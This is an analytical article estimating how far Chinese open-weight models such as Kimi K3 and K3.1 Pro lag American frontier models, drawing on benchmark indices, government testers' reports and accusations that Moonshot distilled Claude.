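The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Epoch AI had not scored K3 when the blogger scaling01 wrote, so scaling01 estimated the score in two ways. Converting K3's Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3, while calculating from individual benchmarks, including Epoch AI's first mathematics results, gave 155.5.

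The second estimate is better but still rough, with a 90 percent range from 153.9 to 158.2. In the scores that Epoch AI (2026) published in May, GPT-5.2 Pro had 154.2 and GPT-5.5 had 158.2. K3's lag could therefore have been anywhere from under three months to about seven. A small difference in score can change the lag by months because several American models had similar scores but were released months apart. scaling01 placed K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released on 5 February. If K3 had scored slightly lower, its lag would have been 5.3 months.

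scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of "everyday usefulness", since more than half its weight was on agentic tasks and short programming problems. That is a fair description, and it explains why both sides could find support in July. A company choosing a model for office work had reason to think the gap was about a month. Someone asking whether Chinese companies could match the hardest things American models do had reason to think it was much longer.

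### What other testers estimated

Government and independent testers have published several other estimates of the lag, most of them for Chinese models other than K3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The lags in the table are based on those models' release dates. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

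| Estimate | Model measured | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
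| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days when the weights came out |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |

CAISI estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from a large set of results. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the difference between the two:

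P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI uses the same kind of curve as Arena, but with tasks in place of rival models. On its charts, a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for general ability and made a separate calculation for cybersecurity. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones.

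The joint assessment in July added K3 to the cyber chart but gave no lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI based K3's position on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than those of the other models. CAISI's earlier report allows a rough estimate, because it gave ExploitBench scores of 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, both above the 32.2 that K3 later scored. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 to 24.4 between the two sets of runs, so they weren't identical, but adjusting for that would put K3 further behind. If K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February, and weaker than GPT-5.5, from April, it was roughly three to five months behind in cybersecurity.

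The GLM-5.2 report also shows why a developer's own results can make the gap look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Both models scored above 95 percent on three mathematics competitions, which left almost no gap to measure. CAISI did not run PortBench on K3 for the July assessment.

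AISI found a lag of four months on short security tasks and close to seven in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. It considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. The overall estimate of four to seven months is lower than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as quickly.

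Other estimates don't show a steady narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, compared with four months in the May estimate. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, closer than K3, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind.

Forecasts differ even more. When scaling01 extended the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index, they showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, the extended lines never crossed. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, but their disagreement shows that K3's launch results weren't enough to predict which country would lead next.

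### How close is Kimi K3.1 Pro?

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the frontier than K3 had. Moonshot opened it to users on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

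K3 scored 44 points on a late revision of version 4.3. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 there, as they did in Willison's comparison, so the scale was probably the same and K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 was about 11 points. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so most of that gain can't have come from size. Moonshot also charged less for K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third below K3's launch prices.

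The lead over most American models didn't last. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also moved to a harder version of the index, so the gap's growth from 3 points isn't all due to American progress.

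Raschka's figures are not affected by the change of version. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, had 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest it will ever be for that model. K3's 95-day lag would have grown to 195 days by 4 November if no better open-weight model had appeared by then.

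Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. The Chinese model was therefore about three months ahead of Ergo.

Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score on a cyber test could therefore reflect that decision more than any limit on what Moonshot can build.

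### The models that American companies held back

All these comparisons use the date an American model became available to the public, which may be months after the company finished it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had been using a version of it since 24 February.

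scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. If so, it would have scored above K3's 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, and including it would lengthen K3's lag on that index from 37 days to 100, counting from its announcement, or to 142, counting from its first use inside Anthropic. Including it would not change K3's lag on Epoch AI's index, because K3 was at the level of models that the public could already use in February or March.

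Held-back models therefore matter most when a Chinese model seems to have almost caught up. Customers can reasonably ignore models they can't buy, but leaving them out is misleading when comparing which country's companies are technically ahead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but the estimates above don't include data on that.

Estimates of how far K3 lagged at launch also don't show how long the next step will take. The blogger scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind, but expected Chinese models to need until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after its announcement. A separate projection for Moonshot alone gave December 2026. The wait was shorter in cybersecurity, at least. In September, Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview less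 than six months earlier, could build complete exploits by itself.

### Did K3 learn from Claude?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company might send a stronger model thousands of programming problems, collect its solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. scaling01 notes that using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers can also count as distillation. The technique is common and often legitimate, but companies such as Anthropic forbid competitors from using their models this way.

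In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale through thousands of unauthorised accounts. This was five months before K3's launch and concerned earlier work. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later claimed that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's best outputs and had access to NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. The Decoder's report on his claims mentions no evidence for either. Moonshot hasn't said what hardware it used, according to O'Brien.

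The dates limit how much K3 could have learned from Fable 5. That model was open to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot could have used it for about 18 days before K3's launch. The main training of such a large model had almost certainly finished by then. Fable 5's answers could still have helped in the last stage, when developers refine a model's behaviour with much smaller sets of examples. Older Claude models had been available for far longer.

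Two other pieces of evidence for distillation are indirect. In January, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. This suggests that its training data included Claude's answers, but such answers are also common on the web, and K2.5 is a different model from K3. The Decoder also read K3's weak cyber results as a sign of distillation, but that explanation doesn't fit its equally weak mathematics results.

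The Chinese government calls the general accusation groundless. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and The Decoder's report includes no reply from the company. Outside researchers have partly defended Moonshot. Florian Brand of the American company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that the concerns were largely overblown because developers use distillation in only a small part of training. Steve Hou of Silicon Data saw "genuine algorithmic innovations" in K3. The American company Thinking Machines, in turn, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to refine its Inkling model.

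Benchmark scores can't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, because they measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it. K3's lead over Fable 5 in frontend work is evidence that it wasn't just a copy, since a copy would not normally outperform the original. But Moonshot could have started from Claude's answers and then improved K3 with its own training. Scores close to Claude's wouldn't prove copying either, since two skilled companies working on the same problems would be expected to get similar results.

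scaling01 looked for traces of distillation in the speed of progress and found that Chinese companies' scores had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. The blogger didn't consider this good evidence either. It is easier to catch up when others have shown what works, and companies can train specifically for well-known tests.

Better evidence would be account records that connect Moonshot to large numbers of requests to Claude in the months before K3, or Moonshot's training data. Unusual mistakes that K3 shares with Claude and with no other model would also help. Knowing whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers wouldn't change K3's scores, but it would help predict the gap, because a company that relies on a stronger model's answers can follow that model closely but would need other methods to get ahead of it.
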